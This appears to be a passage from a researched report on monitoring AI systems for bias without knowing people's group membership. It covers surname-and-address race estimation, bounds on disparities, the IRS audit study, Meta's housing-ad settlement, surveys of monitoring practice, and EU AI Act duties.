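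The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group. The assumption fails if, for example, most members of group B with this surname settled in a different city. The true probability for this applicant would then be lower than 73%.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million. The case was controversial, partly because tests on mortgage data suggested that the method exaggerated differences between groups.

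### How wrong guesses distort the gap

Chen and colleagues explain the exaggeration with an invented lender that serves two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. If the lender decides on income alone, it approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. It therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

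An analyst who doesn't know anyone's group might assign each applicant to the majority group in their neighbourhood. Everyone in the richer neighbourhood then counts as A and everyone in the poorer one as B, so the measured gap is 100 points. The mistakes aren't random, because the members of group B whom the analyst misclassifies are exactly the ones who got loans.

Under a second, compensating policy, the lender approves 80% of group B and 70% of group A in the richer neighbourhood, and 30% of group B and 20% of group A in the poorer one. Group B has a higher approval rate than group A in both neighbourhoods but a lower one overall, because a larger share of its members live in the poorer neighbourhood.

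Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead. Each applicant in the richer neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B.

| Policy | True gap | Gap if everyone joins the likelier group | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income-only | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Compensating | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Weighting gives the right answer only if neighbours have the same average chance of approval whichever group they belong to. Under the compensating policy, group B's applicants do better than their neighbours, so weighting exaggerates the gap, whereas it would understate the gap if they did worse. This is a serious weakness because a regulator would most want to catch lenders that treat neighbours differently by race.

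Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included applicants' self-reported race. The public data had no surnames, so the estimates used only the census tract. Assigning people to a group overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the probability required to assign someone to a group from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement, and the share of applicants left out rose from 6.5% to 63%.

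The error can also change over time. If it stayed constant, the monitor could still be useful because it would show the right trend, even if the level was wrong. Suppose the two neighbourhoods become more mixed, so that each is 60% one group and 40% the other. Under the income-only policy, the true gap falls from 40 points to 20, but the analyst who assigns everyone to the local majority still measures a gap of 100 points. Weighting shows the fall only if the analyst updates the neighbourhood figures, and the full US census happens only every ten years.

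After *Fairness Under Unawareness*, researchers tried to correct such errors without deciding who belongs to which group. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) treats the problem as quantification, which means estimating a group's share of a set of people. To find group B's approval rate, the lender needs only the number of group B applicants among those it approved and among those it refused.

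A simple version of quantification starts with a classifier whose error rates the lender knows. Suppose it recognises 80% of group B's applicants and wrongly puts 5% of group A's in group B. In the lender's month, it would label 1,128 of the 6,060 approved applicants as group B, when the true number is 1,100. Among the refused, it would label 872 instead of 900. Taken at face value, these counts give a gap of about 5 points instead of 7. The lender can correct the first count like this:

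$$\frac{1{,}128 - 0.05 \times 6{,}060}{0.80 - 0.05} = 1{,}100$$

The same correction turns 872 into 900, but it works only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates among approved and refused applicants. That condition fails in the two-neighbourhood example, because group B's approved applicants were the most likely to be misclassified.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the unknown groups

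Kallus and colleagues prove that an analyst generally can't determine the gap between groups from names, addresses and decisions, however many records are available, because different gaps fit the same data equally well. An analyst can determine it only if names and addresses perfectly predict either the group or the decision, or by adding an assumption. Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate the full range of gaps that the data allow.

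Take the richer neighbourhood under the compensating policy. It has 100 applicants, 70 of them from group A, and the lender approves 73. Even if it approved all 30 applicants from group B, the other 43 approvals must have gone to group A. It can't have approved more than 70 from group A, because there are no more. In general, with $n$ applicants, $n_A$ of them from group A, and $m$ approvals:

$$\max(0,\; n_A + m - n) \;\le\; \text{approvals in group A} \;\le\; \min(n_A,\; m)$$

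In the poorer neighbourhood, where the lender approved 27 applicants, between 0 and 27 of them were from group A. Across both neighbourhoods, the lender approved between 43 and 97 of group A's 100 applicants. It approved 100 people in all, so it approved between 3 and 57 of group B's 100. The gap could be anything from 14 points in favour of group B to 94 points in favour of group A. Under the income-only policy, the address determines every decision, so the lower and upper bounds both equal the true gap of 40 points.

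Real mortgage data gave results closer to those for the compensating policy. Kallus and colleagues used 14,903 applications, with county and income as proxies for race. Every range they calculated for the gap in approval rates between one race and the others included both the true gap and zero. The ranges narrowed somewhat when they assumed that the relevant probabilities change only gradually with income. White applicants' approval rate then appeared to be higher than Black applicants' or about the same.

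The method did better on the records of 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. Genetic variants that affect the dose are also closely related to race, so they predict it much better than county does. The bounds showed that a dosing model was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose than other patients who needed one. A lender has no information that predicts race this well, so its bounds will usually be too wide to show which group is worse off.

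### Racial disparity in US tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) faced the same difficulty in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, which used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The bounds from Kallus and colleagues could not show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. Elzayn and colleagues got a much narrower range by adding assumptions they could check.

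They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and a census area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first was the weighting method described above. For the second, they fitted a straight line to audit rates against the estimated probabilities and took the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

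Weighting underestimates the gap if Black taxpayers are audited more than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The line overestimates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with higher estimated probabilities are audited more, perhaps because they live in poorer areas. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The linked North Carolina voter records, which included self-reported race, supported both conditions for taxpayers as a whole.

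This check is essential because both methods can overestimate the gap. Under the compensating policy in the lending example, the true gap is 10 points, but weighting gives 18 and the line gives an impossible 115.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate was about 0.5%. Results were similar for four other years between 2010 and 2018, so an agency could repeat the measurement regularly without asking anyone's race.

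Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, where the difference was about 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points. IRS software automatically selected most of the claimants who were audited, and it did not use race. But its main program looked for people who had overclaimed credits, rather than those who had underreported the most tax from any source. In simulations, a program that aimed for the largest total underpayment would have audited Black claimants less often than others. As with the hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness, much of the disparity came from the choice of what to predict.

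The evidence is weaker for people who did not claim the credit. The estimates put their gap at 0.10 to 0.18 points, but the higher figure may not be a true upper limit, because the actual gap for this group in the North Carolina data was slightly larger than the estimate from the line.

### Counting without seeing individual answers

A trusted third party can hold the sensitive answers and return only totals. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched taxpayers with voters in a separate, firewalled environment and gave the other researchers anonymised results. The lender could do something similar by sending its decisions to an outside body that collects applicants' answers. This works only if people trust that body, and the data it holds would be a valuable target for hackers.

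Encrypted computation reduces the need for trust. Suppose group B is coded as 1 and group A as 0. A group B applicant's phone splits the 1 into two random-looking numbers, such as 6,200 for a regulator and 3,801 for the lender, neither of which reveals the applicant's group by itself. Together they add up to 10,001, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10,000.

The lender adds its numbers for everyone it approved, and the regulator adds its numbers for the same applications. The sum of the two totals leaves a remainder of 1,100, which is the number of approved applicants in group B. Repeating this for refused applicants gives 900, so the lender can work out group B's approval rate without learning anyone's group.

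Applicants still have to answer truthfully, and the lender and the regulator must not share their individual numbers. Frequent monitoring could also reveal applicants' answers. If the lender requested a new total after every decision, the total would rise by one whenever the latest applicant belonged to group B. Monthly totals with a minimum group size are safer, though they delay detection. If the totals show a problem, the lender can't pick out group B's refused applications to read them, so the third party would have to do it.

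Writing in 2018, Chen and colleagues gave the lack of secure protocols for such comparisons as a reason why assessors had to estimate race.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The largest public test of monitoring with estimated race came from a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of discriminating in how it targeted and delivered housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled and paid a $115,054 penalty. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required the company to build a Variance Reduction System to make the people who saw a housing ad more like those eligible to see it.

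Meta took users' sex from their profiles and estimated their race or ethnicity with a version of BISG designed to protect privacy. It could use the results only in aggregate. Suppose women make up 50% of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads each person has recently seen, but only 42% of a housing ad's displays. The variance is 8 points, which is within a 10-point limit but exceeds a 5-point one.

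In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) set out how many ads had to be within each limit. These were the targets for the end of 2023, for ads with more than 1,000 displays:

| Characteristic | Ads within 10 points | Ads within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 91.7% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 81.0% | 61.0% |

So Meta could comply even if 39% of these ads missed the 5-point limit for race. Every four months it had to report its results to the government and to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse.

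Guidehouse verified that Meta had met its targets in the first reporting period, which ended in April 2023, and did so again in its fifth report, which covered May to August 2024. For the last four months of 2023, Guidehouse found that 81.3% of ads with at least 300 displays were within 10 points on estimated race, against a target of 80.1%, and 58.8% were within 5 points, against a target of 56.8%. Its calculations matched Meta's exactly. But it worked from a dataset that Meta supplied and had no disaggregated records for the period, so it supplemented its analysis with an artificial dataset.

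These reports are good evidence that Meta calculated the agreed figures correctly, but weaker evidence that people in different groups had equal access to housing ads. An ad can be balanced by estimated race but unbalanced by actual race, for the reasons Chen and colleagues give. The measure also counts displays rather than people, so showing an ad ten times to each of 100 women counts the same as showing it once to each of 1,000. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the settlement's terms and the system reduced discrimination in practice. By then, Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

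Court supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026. There seems to be no public notice of an extension, and no public account of whether Meta kept the system running afterwards. The agreement required reviews throughout the term, but their publication appears to have stopped much earlier. The latest review on the Justice Department's web page about the case dates from October 2024, with an update that December. Guidehouse may have continued the reviews without anyone publishing the results.

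The policy tracker ConductAtlas (2026) recorded changes to only two sentences on Meta's rules page for housing ads between 28 June and 1 August 2026. That page is for advertisers, so it contains little information about how Meta's own software delivers the ads. Meta could have switched off the system the day after the term ended, and outsiders might not know.

### Whether anyone should collect or guess this information

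One objection to recording group membership is that a list of people's race, religion or disability is useful to anyone who wants to discriminate against them. Someone could steal it, and a later owner or government could use it for another purpose. European data protection law restricts the use of such information partly for this reason. Guessing people's group membership doesn't remove the danger, because a lender could act on a 73% probability just as it could on a definite answer, and the applicant would have had no chance to refuse or to correct the guess.

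Another objection is that the categories are crude. The tax study sorted everyone into Black and non-Black, counting people who described themselves as multiracial or Hispanic as non-Black. The mortgage data put Asian and Pacific Islander applicants in one group, so a comparison would miss a model that treated Vietnamese applicants badly and Japanese applicants well.

Estimating race from names and addresses also introduces distortion. Only 4.4% of taxpayers had an estimated probability of 90% or more of being Black, although about 12% of the US population was Black. A probability that high required distinctive names and an address in an area where nearly everyone was Black. A Black family with a common surname in a mostly White suburb would therefore get little weight in the estimate.

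The IRS did not record taxpayers' race and its audit software never used it, yet the agency audited Black taxpayers about three to five times as often as other taxpayers. Without some estimate of race, the agency could have gone on believing that its selection was neutral.

The risk that group data will be misused is a good reason to restrict access to it, but bias monitoring mostly needs totals. An operator can store people's voluntary answers separately from the files that its staff and models use, delete them after a fixed period, and let an outside body compute the figures. Crude categories are a harder problem. People could choose several categories or describe themselves in their own words, but finer groups are smaller, so the operator would need longer to detect a gap in any of them.

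An operator that won't ask people whether they are disabled usually has no reasonable way to guess. The government's complaint against Meta alleged discrimination by disability, religion and family status as well as by race and sex. The system Meta built measured only sex and an estimate of race, so its results can't show whether disabled people were less likely to see a housing ad.

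## Why is bias monitoring often left behind?

Missing group data makes bias harder to monitor, but many organisations that have the data still don't monitor bias. There seems to be no survey of how many deployed systems have continuous bias monitoring. The available figures cover related activities, such as checking a model for bias at least once, and mostly show that bias gets less attention than overall performance.

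### What hospitals report

The largest survey covers American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues analysed it for the US health department's technology policy office in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). The 2024 figures below come from 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI, such as models that estimate a patient's risk of readmission.

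| Activity | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated for accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Evaluated for bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after release | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Evaluation for bias trailed evaluation for accuracy by 19 percentage points in 2023 and 14 in 2024. The share of hospitals that evaluated at least one model for bias rose only from 73% to 74%, so the improvement came from hospitals checking more of their models. Chang and colleagues don't explain the improvement. The response rate fell from 58% to 51%, and although the researchers weighted the answers by type of hospital, the hospitals that replied may still be the more diligent ones.

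The question about monitoring after release did not mention bias, so a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could answer yes. A hospital could also count a one-time bias evaluation done before deployment. The share of hospitals that monitor all or most of their models for bias could therefore be from zero to 58%.

Only about 5% of hospitals said they had evaluated none of their models for bias, while 21% didn't know. The survey usually went to the chief information officer, but only 41% of hospitals listed IT staff among those accountable for evaluating AI. Some of the "don't know" answers may come from hospitals where a clinical committee evaluates the models and the respondent doesn't know about it.

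The 2023 results have also been reported misleadingly. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* states that only 44% of hospitals evaluated their models for bias, but that figure matches the share that evaluated all or most of their models. The share that evaluated any was much higher.

Published national figures on bias still seem to stop at 2024. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHAIT Layout* (2026) describes the data file from the 2025 round, so newer results may arrive soon. In its questionnaire for the following round, the American Hospital Association (2026) again asks what share of predictive models each hospital has evaluated on its own data, with a separate question for generative AI.

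### Researchers and developers

*From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) reports a smaller survey in which 73 people in the Netherlands who use machine learning in public health were asked directly about fairness monitoring. Of these, 41 said they did none and 18 said they did a minimal amount, together 81%. The paper's text puts moderate or stronger monitoring at 11%, but its table gives 14 people, or 19%. The 11% matches only those who answered "strong" or "fully".

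Respondents did look for bias in other ways. Two-thirds used sensitivity analysis, and about half examined demographic variables or discussed bias informally, but only 14% used fairness metrics. The sample was recruited through 105 personal invitations, social media and events, and Altamirano and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole field. Just over half the respondents were academics or researchers, some of whom may never have had a deployed system to monitor.

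In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build AI systems, with experience in 23 countries. They asked how the teams checked whether a system was fair. Eleven relied on ordinary performance metrics such as accuracy, 12 did little or no evaluation, and three used explicit fairness metrics. These counts are approximate because at least two people appear in two of the groups. One interviewee, describing a COVID-19 dataset, said that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair".

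The interviews were mostly about development, and with only 26 people they can't establish how common any practice is. But they show how a team could sincerely report that it had checked for fairness without ever comparing two groups.

### Outside audits in the Global South

Where operators don't monitor for bias, outside audits may be the only check, and in much of the world they are rare. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than 20 published outside audits and assessments of deployed systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. By the paper's strictest definition, there were 10 to 15. For comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

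The total depends heavily on what counts as an audit. The paper describes eight cases it treats as audits, five in Latin America and three in India. The organisations that commissioned two of the Latin American audits never released them. The paper also mentions lighter assessments of more than a dozen public systems in Chile and 13 projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Including these would take the total well past 20.

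Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, but *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) may qualify. It audits YouTube's search results for COVID-19 misinformation in the United States and South Africa. Galdon Clavell and Magaard may have excluded global platforms or missed this study. The study also describes audit research as skewed towards Western countries, so audits in Sub-Saharan Africa are probably rare, even if zero is too low a count.

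Both researchers write for Eticas, which carries out such audits and would benefit if funders required more of them. Their count is also weak evidence about bias monitoring, because an audit happens once and may look for something other than bias. In Buenos Aires, for example, court-ordered experts found that a facial recognition system for tracking fugitives had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list.

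### Guidance and tools

Official guidance does little to prompt operators to monitor bias. Fairness is not one of the six monitoring categories in NIST AI 800-4, and the categories' definitions and sample quotations don't mention bias or demographic groups. The nearest remark comes from a workshop participant, who asked "how do we see certain groups aren't disproportionately experiencing an adverse event". Rao and colleagues filed this under large-scale impacts, in a discussion of how to measure benefits to people.

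It's hard to tell why fairness is absent from the list. Participants in the largest workshop could name missing categories, and the staff revised the list afterwards, but the document doesn't report what anyone proposed. Its focus on generative AI may have contributed, because a chatbot has no approval rate to compare. An operator could monitor bias under functionality, compliance or large-scale impacts, but could also measure something in every category without comparing demographic groups, as the lender did in the earlier examples.

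The omission is older than NIST's document. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues, provides a checklist of 28 tests based on Google's experience of running machine learning systems. Seven concern monitoring and cover changes in software the model depends on, invalid inputs, differences between training and live data, out-of-date models, numerical errors, computing speed and prediction quality. Narla points out that none of the seven covers fairness.

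The tests of the model itself include one for fairness, which checks whether predictions "differ materially" between groups of users. Breck and colleagues recommend running every test as often as possible, so a team that followed the whole checklist would repeat the fairness test after release. Operations staff who were given only the monitoring list would not run it.

Some guidance does recommend monitoring fairness. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) reviewed 65 blog posts, reports and other non-academic documents, and found fairness monitoring and evaluation among the practices those documents described. But the study searched for documents about fairness, so it doesn't show that general guidance covers fairness monitoring. Its monitoring and evaluation category was also broad enough to include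 a passage about keeping a system's automatic logs for a specified period, which would help with monitoring but doesn't involve comparing people's results.

The two best-known open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, each produce a report on a model at a single point in time. An engineer could schedule either one to run on every month's decisions, but would have to build the alerts and store the past results separately. Amazon's Clarify automated this, but closed to new customers in July. FairMon, a research tool, now offers live charts and triggers. The software could be more convenient, but a lender could calculate each group's monthly approval rate in a spreadsheet.

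### Missing data and disputed measures

The Dutch survey allows a rough test of whether missing data is the main obstacle. Of the 73 respondents, 39 used demographic variables when they assessed bias, but only 14 reported moderate or stronger fairness monitoring. At least 25 people therefore had some demographic data and still did little or no fairness monitoring. Missing data may still be a cause, since data collected for a study may not be available for live cases, but it can't be the whole explanation.

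Data problems were also the obstacle developers mentioned most often, reported by 12 of the 26 interviewees. Most of their examples involved training data with too few people from some groups, such as women or people with dark skin. This is a reason to expect bias in the finished system and therefore to monitor it, although differences between groups are harder to measure when a group is small.

Sometimes group data is missing because the developers removed it, hoping to make the system fairer. Eticas found this when it audited a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children on their risk of harm. The developers had left out whether a child was indigenous. Indigenous children still received higher predicted risks, scoring 1.0 on Eticas's disparity measure against 0.78 for other children. Without the variable, no one could monitor this difference from the model's own inputs. Eticas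 recommended collecting data on indigenous status for evaluation only.

It is hard to agree on how to measure fairness because the usual measures can conflict. But only four of the 26 people interviewed named unclear definitions or metrics as a challenge in applying fairness. NIST's participants complained about missing metrics and thresholds for every kind of monitoring, so the problem affects accuracy too, yet hospitals still evaluate accuracy more often than bias.

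The lack of an agreed limit may hinder bias monitoring more than the choice between measures does. An operator can record several measures with little extra work, but if nobody has decided how large a gap is acceptable, no figure will trigger an alarm. In the Dutch survey, 58% of respondents said that their projects defined fairness minimally or not at all, and a project without a definition is unlikely to have a limit.

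### Divided responsibility

A company that buys a model may assume the provider has checked it for bias, but the provider may have no access to the decisions the buyer makes with it. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% had models from the company that supplied their patient-record software, so most faced some version of this problem.

The evidence is mixed on whether relying on outside developers reduces bias checks. The University of Minnesota reports that hospitals relying on them were less likely to evaluate their models. But Chang and colleagues found that hospitals using the market-leading records vendor were more likely to evaluate accuracy and bias locally, so buying a model doesn't prevent a hospital from checking it. That vendor may provide better tools, or its customers may be larger and richer.

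Responsibility can also be unclear inside an organisation. About three-quarters of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating AI, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers could catch more faults than one, and Chang and colleagues compare the arrangement to the layers of oversight in banks. But each body could also assume that another is checking for bias. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

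The problem is worse when many organisations contribute to one system. Eticas assessed a platform that gives farming advice to smallholders in Kenya and India. The platform uses data, models and services from different suppliers. The platform's team had tested its answers carefully, but the assessment raised the question of who was responsible for correcting the advice once it reached a farmer. If the advice were worse for women farmers, each supplier might reasonably regard the problem as someone else's.

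### Cost and demand

Money affects how much organisations monitor. In the 2023 hospital survey, hospitals with more funding and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models. But funding doesn't explain why bias gets less attention than accuracy. Once a hospital has matched its predictions with outcomes, calculating the error rate separately for men and women takes little extra work. The larger costs come later, when someone has to investigate a gap and perhaps rebuild the model.

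A lack of demand fits the interviews better. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 interviewees said it played no part in the decision. Sixteen also put delivering features ahead of fairness. One interviewee called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake", and another said there had been no trade-off to make because there was no requirement. A third, a data science manager, said fairness would lose out "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement".

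These accounts suggest that developers would do more if a client asked. Four of the 26 treated fairness as a core value, and one said he would extend a deadline if he couldn't guarantee it. In the Dutch survey, 84% of respondents would accept a small or moderate loss of accuracy to make a system fairer. People tend to give the respectable answer to such questions, but the results don't suggest much outright hostility to making systems fairer.

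Monitoring products face the same problem. One of NIST's participants said that developers need "customer buy-in" to build monitoring features, because customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for them. This applies to all monitoring, but especially to bias monitoring. A lender can see how a model that predicts defaults better will save it money, but it may think that paying for a bias monitor will only reveal problems.

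Galdon Clavell and Magaard make the same argument about audits in the Global South. They attribute the shortage of auditors to a shortage of funding, because skilled people go where someone will pay for the work. They contrast the region with the United Kingdom, where a 2024 government study identified 524 firms selling AI assurance goods and services. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but less than 0.5% of that, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance.

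Their 13 assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region offer some support. The development teams willingly shared documents, code and data, and the assessors found fixable problems in every system. But a team that followed all the recommendations received no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no extra funding. The assessments took place because a German development agency supported them, which shows that a funder can get a system examined. But an assessment is a single event, and the arrangement included no money for continued measurement.

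### Fear of creating evidence

A lender that calculates a 7-point gap in approval rates has a record that it knew about the gap. If a rejected applicant later sues, her lawyers may ask for that record and want to know what the lender did about it. If the lender has never done the calculation, it has no such record to hand over, so its own lawyers might well advise against doing it, especially if the lender has no budget for fixing what it finds.

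There is little direct evidence of how much the incentive matters, although it is easy to understand. Rao and colleagues cite legal exposure as a reason companies disclose little about their data, and one of their participants said that some people have incentives to hide information that is useful to society but unfavourable to them. Both remarks are about sharing information rather than collecting it. Legal risk isn't among the main challenges that Boufaied and colleagues identified in their interviews. However, engineers may not hear what lawyers tell their managers, and few people would volunteer such a motive to a researcher.

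The unpublished audits may help explain why bias monitoring lags. Eticas delivered its report on the child-welfare system in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Besides the finding on indigenous children, the report showed that the system gave higher scores to children from poorer areas and missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. A second audit, of a national system for matching job seekers with vacancies, also remained unpublished. The paper gives no reason in either case. The institutions may have feared lawsuits, but political embarrassment would be enough to explain the decisions.

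If organisations do fear creating evidence, some may monitor bias but keep the results confidential. Surveys and published audits would then underestimate how much monitoring takes place. The public would be no better informed, but the people affected might still benefit from unannounced corrections.

Avoiding measurement is also risky. Researchers have found gaps between groups in hiring, healthcare and welfare systems using records the operators already held, and a court can order an operator to produce the same records. An operator that had not measured its gap would then learn about it at the same time as its opponents.

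### Harm to people who aren't the customer

When a model approves someone who defaults, the lender sees the loss in its accounts. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant loses the loan, and the lender never learns about the interest it missed. If these wrongful refusals fall mainly on one group, the lender's own figures may still look healthy. The company that sold the model is even further from the harm, since its customer is the lender.

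One of NIST's participants complained of a lack of requirements or incentives for AI makers and deployers "to worry about harms to human stakeholders". Missing data, cost and unclear responsibility make every kind of monitoring harder, but this lack would also lead operators to monitor accuracy before bias, because inaccuracy usually hurts the operator. This explanation also fits the interviews, in which fairness tended to get attention when a client asked for it.

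The child-welfare system is an extreme case. Its direct users are local childhood offices, which receive monthly lists of children to prioritise. A family the model scores wrongly has no contract to cancel and may not know the score exists. The system was audited only because the international institution that had funded it asked for an audit, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe as rare.

The argument has some limits. A hospital's patients are closer to being its customers than a lender's rejected applicants are, and hospitals can lose money and reputation if they treat a group badly. Chatbot users can also switch to a competitor, but only if they notice the bias, and a user who sees only the replies she gets has nothing to compare them with.

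### Is checking accuracy by group enough?

Some engineers would say the shortfall in bias monitoring is small, because an organisation that checks accuracy separately for each group has already covered fairness, and a second programme would add only paperwork. This is partly right. A hospital that tracks missed cases and false alarms for each protected group is monitoring bias, whatever it calls the work, as long as the outcome it uses reflects patients' real needs. Some of the hospitals that reported monitoring after release may do this.

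But a single accuracy figure for each group can hide a serious difference. Suppose a hospital model assesses 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 200 in each group will deteriorate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients the model misses | 20 | 80 |
| Stable patients it flags by mistake | 80 | 20 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of deteriorating patients missed | 10% | 40% |

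The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it is four times as likely to miss a deteriorating patient in group B as one in group A. The hospital would see this only if it counted missed patients and false alarms separately.

The choice of groups to compare also matters. Robot Laura, a system used in Brazilian hospitals, predicts which patients will deteriorate. Eticas examined 2,874 records from one hospital and found that the system missed only about 5% to 6% of cases overall. But among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of its warnings about men were correct, compared with 39.3% for women. It also missed cases among women of that age at 1.43 times the comparison rate, outside the auditors' acceptable range. Some of these subgroups were probably small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a check by sex alone would have understated the problem.

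Teams often divide their data along other lines. Breck and colleagues recommend checking a model's quality on important "slices" of data, and their examples are users by country, users by how often they use a product, and films by genre. In one of their examples, such a check reveals that accuracy in one country fell by 50% while overall accuracy improved by 1%. But a team could pass all of these checks without looking at race, sex or disability, and their checklist has a separate test for fairness.

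Even a careful check of both kinds of error needs the right outcome data. The American hospital software described earlier looked sound when judged on patients' costs, and a lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find wrongful refusals, the lender would have to look beyond its accuracy figures, starting with approval rates.

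## What monitoring does the law require?

Some laws require an organisation to monitor an AI system after release, but very few require it to compare how the system treats different groups. Discrimination law can still make a lender pay for a model that treats one group unfairly, but it usually applies only after somebody has found the unfair treatment, and it rarely requires the lender to look for it.

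| Rule | General monitoring | Monitoring for bias | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 (providers) | Required | Not named | Applies, but the requirements it depends on start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (deployers) | Required | Not named | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US memorandum M-24-10 | Required | Required | Replaced in April 2025 |
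| US memorandum M-25-21 | Required | No separate duty | Took the place of M-24-10 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Not required | Not required | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's insurance law | Required | Required | In force |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Not required | Yearly audit only | Enforced since July 2023 |

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess whether people are creditworthy. If the lender in the example operated in the EU, its model would be high-risk.

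Under the current text of Article 72 of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 72*, a provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. The purpose is to check that the system still meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2.

Article 72 doesn't mention bias, but two of those requirements relate to it. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against them. Article 9 requires them to manage risks to fundamental rights, using what they learn from monitoring.

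Article 10 is the weaker basis for a duty to monitor bias, because it concerns the data used to build the system. If the gap between groups' approval rates at the lender grew because different people started to apply, the provider could argue that its training data was as good as before. Article 9 is harder to avoid, because it covers risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. A provider that never compared groups would probably struggle to show that it had managed this risk, but neither article explicitly requires it to calculate approval rates by group.

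The provider also needs the lender's data, but Article 72 says only that deployers "may" supply it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must themselves monitor the system's operation, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. They base their monitoring on the provider's instructions, so if the instructions leave out bias, a deployer could leave it out too.

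Six months is also too short for many bias measures. By the time a one-year loan falls due, the lender could have deleted the log of how the model reached its decision. Under the Act, a bank counts as meeting the Article 26 monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in EU financial law, which also cover how it keeps logs.

### The 2026 postponement

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, delayed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

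The postponement covers Articles 9, 10 and 26 but not Article 72, which is in a different chapter and has applied since August 2026. This makes little difference in practice, because the requirements that providers must monitor compliance with under Article 72 don't yet apply, and the rules that define a high-risk system have also been postponed.

Many existing systems may be exempt for longer, because the requirements will cover a system released before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could argue that routine retraining on recent loans isn't a change of design, although retraining can widen a gap between groups. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

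The amendment also weakened the rules on what a monitoring plan must contain. The original text (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*) required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Commission now has to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements start. The Commission could use the guidance to recommend comparing results by group, but providers would not have to follow it.

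### Permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other kinds of AI system.

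The extension matters because it is the deployer that has the live decisions to compare.

Article 4a is already in force, so organisations can use it before the high-risk requirements begin. For deployers, however, it is only a permission. The European Union specified that the new paragraph "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias.

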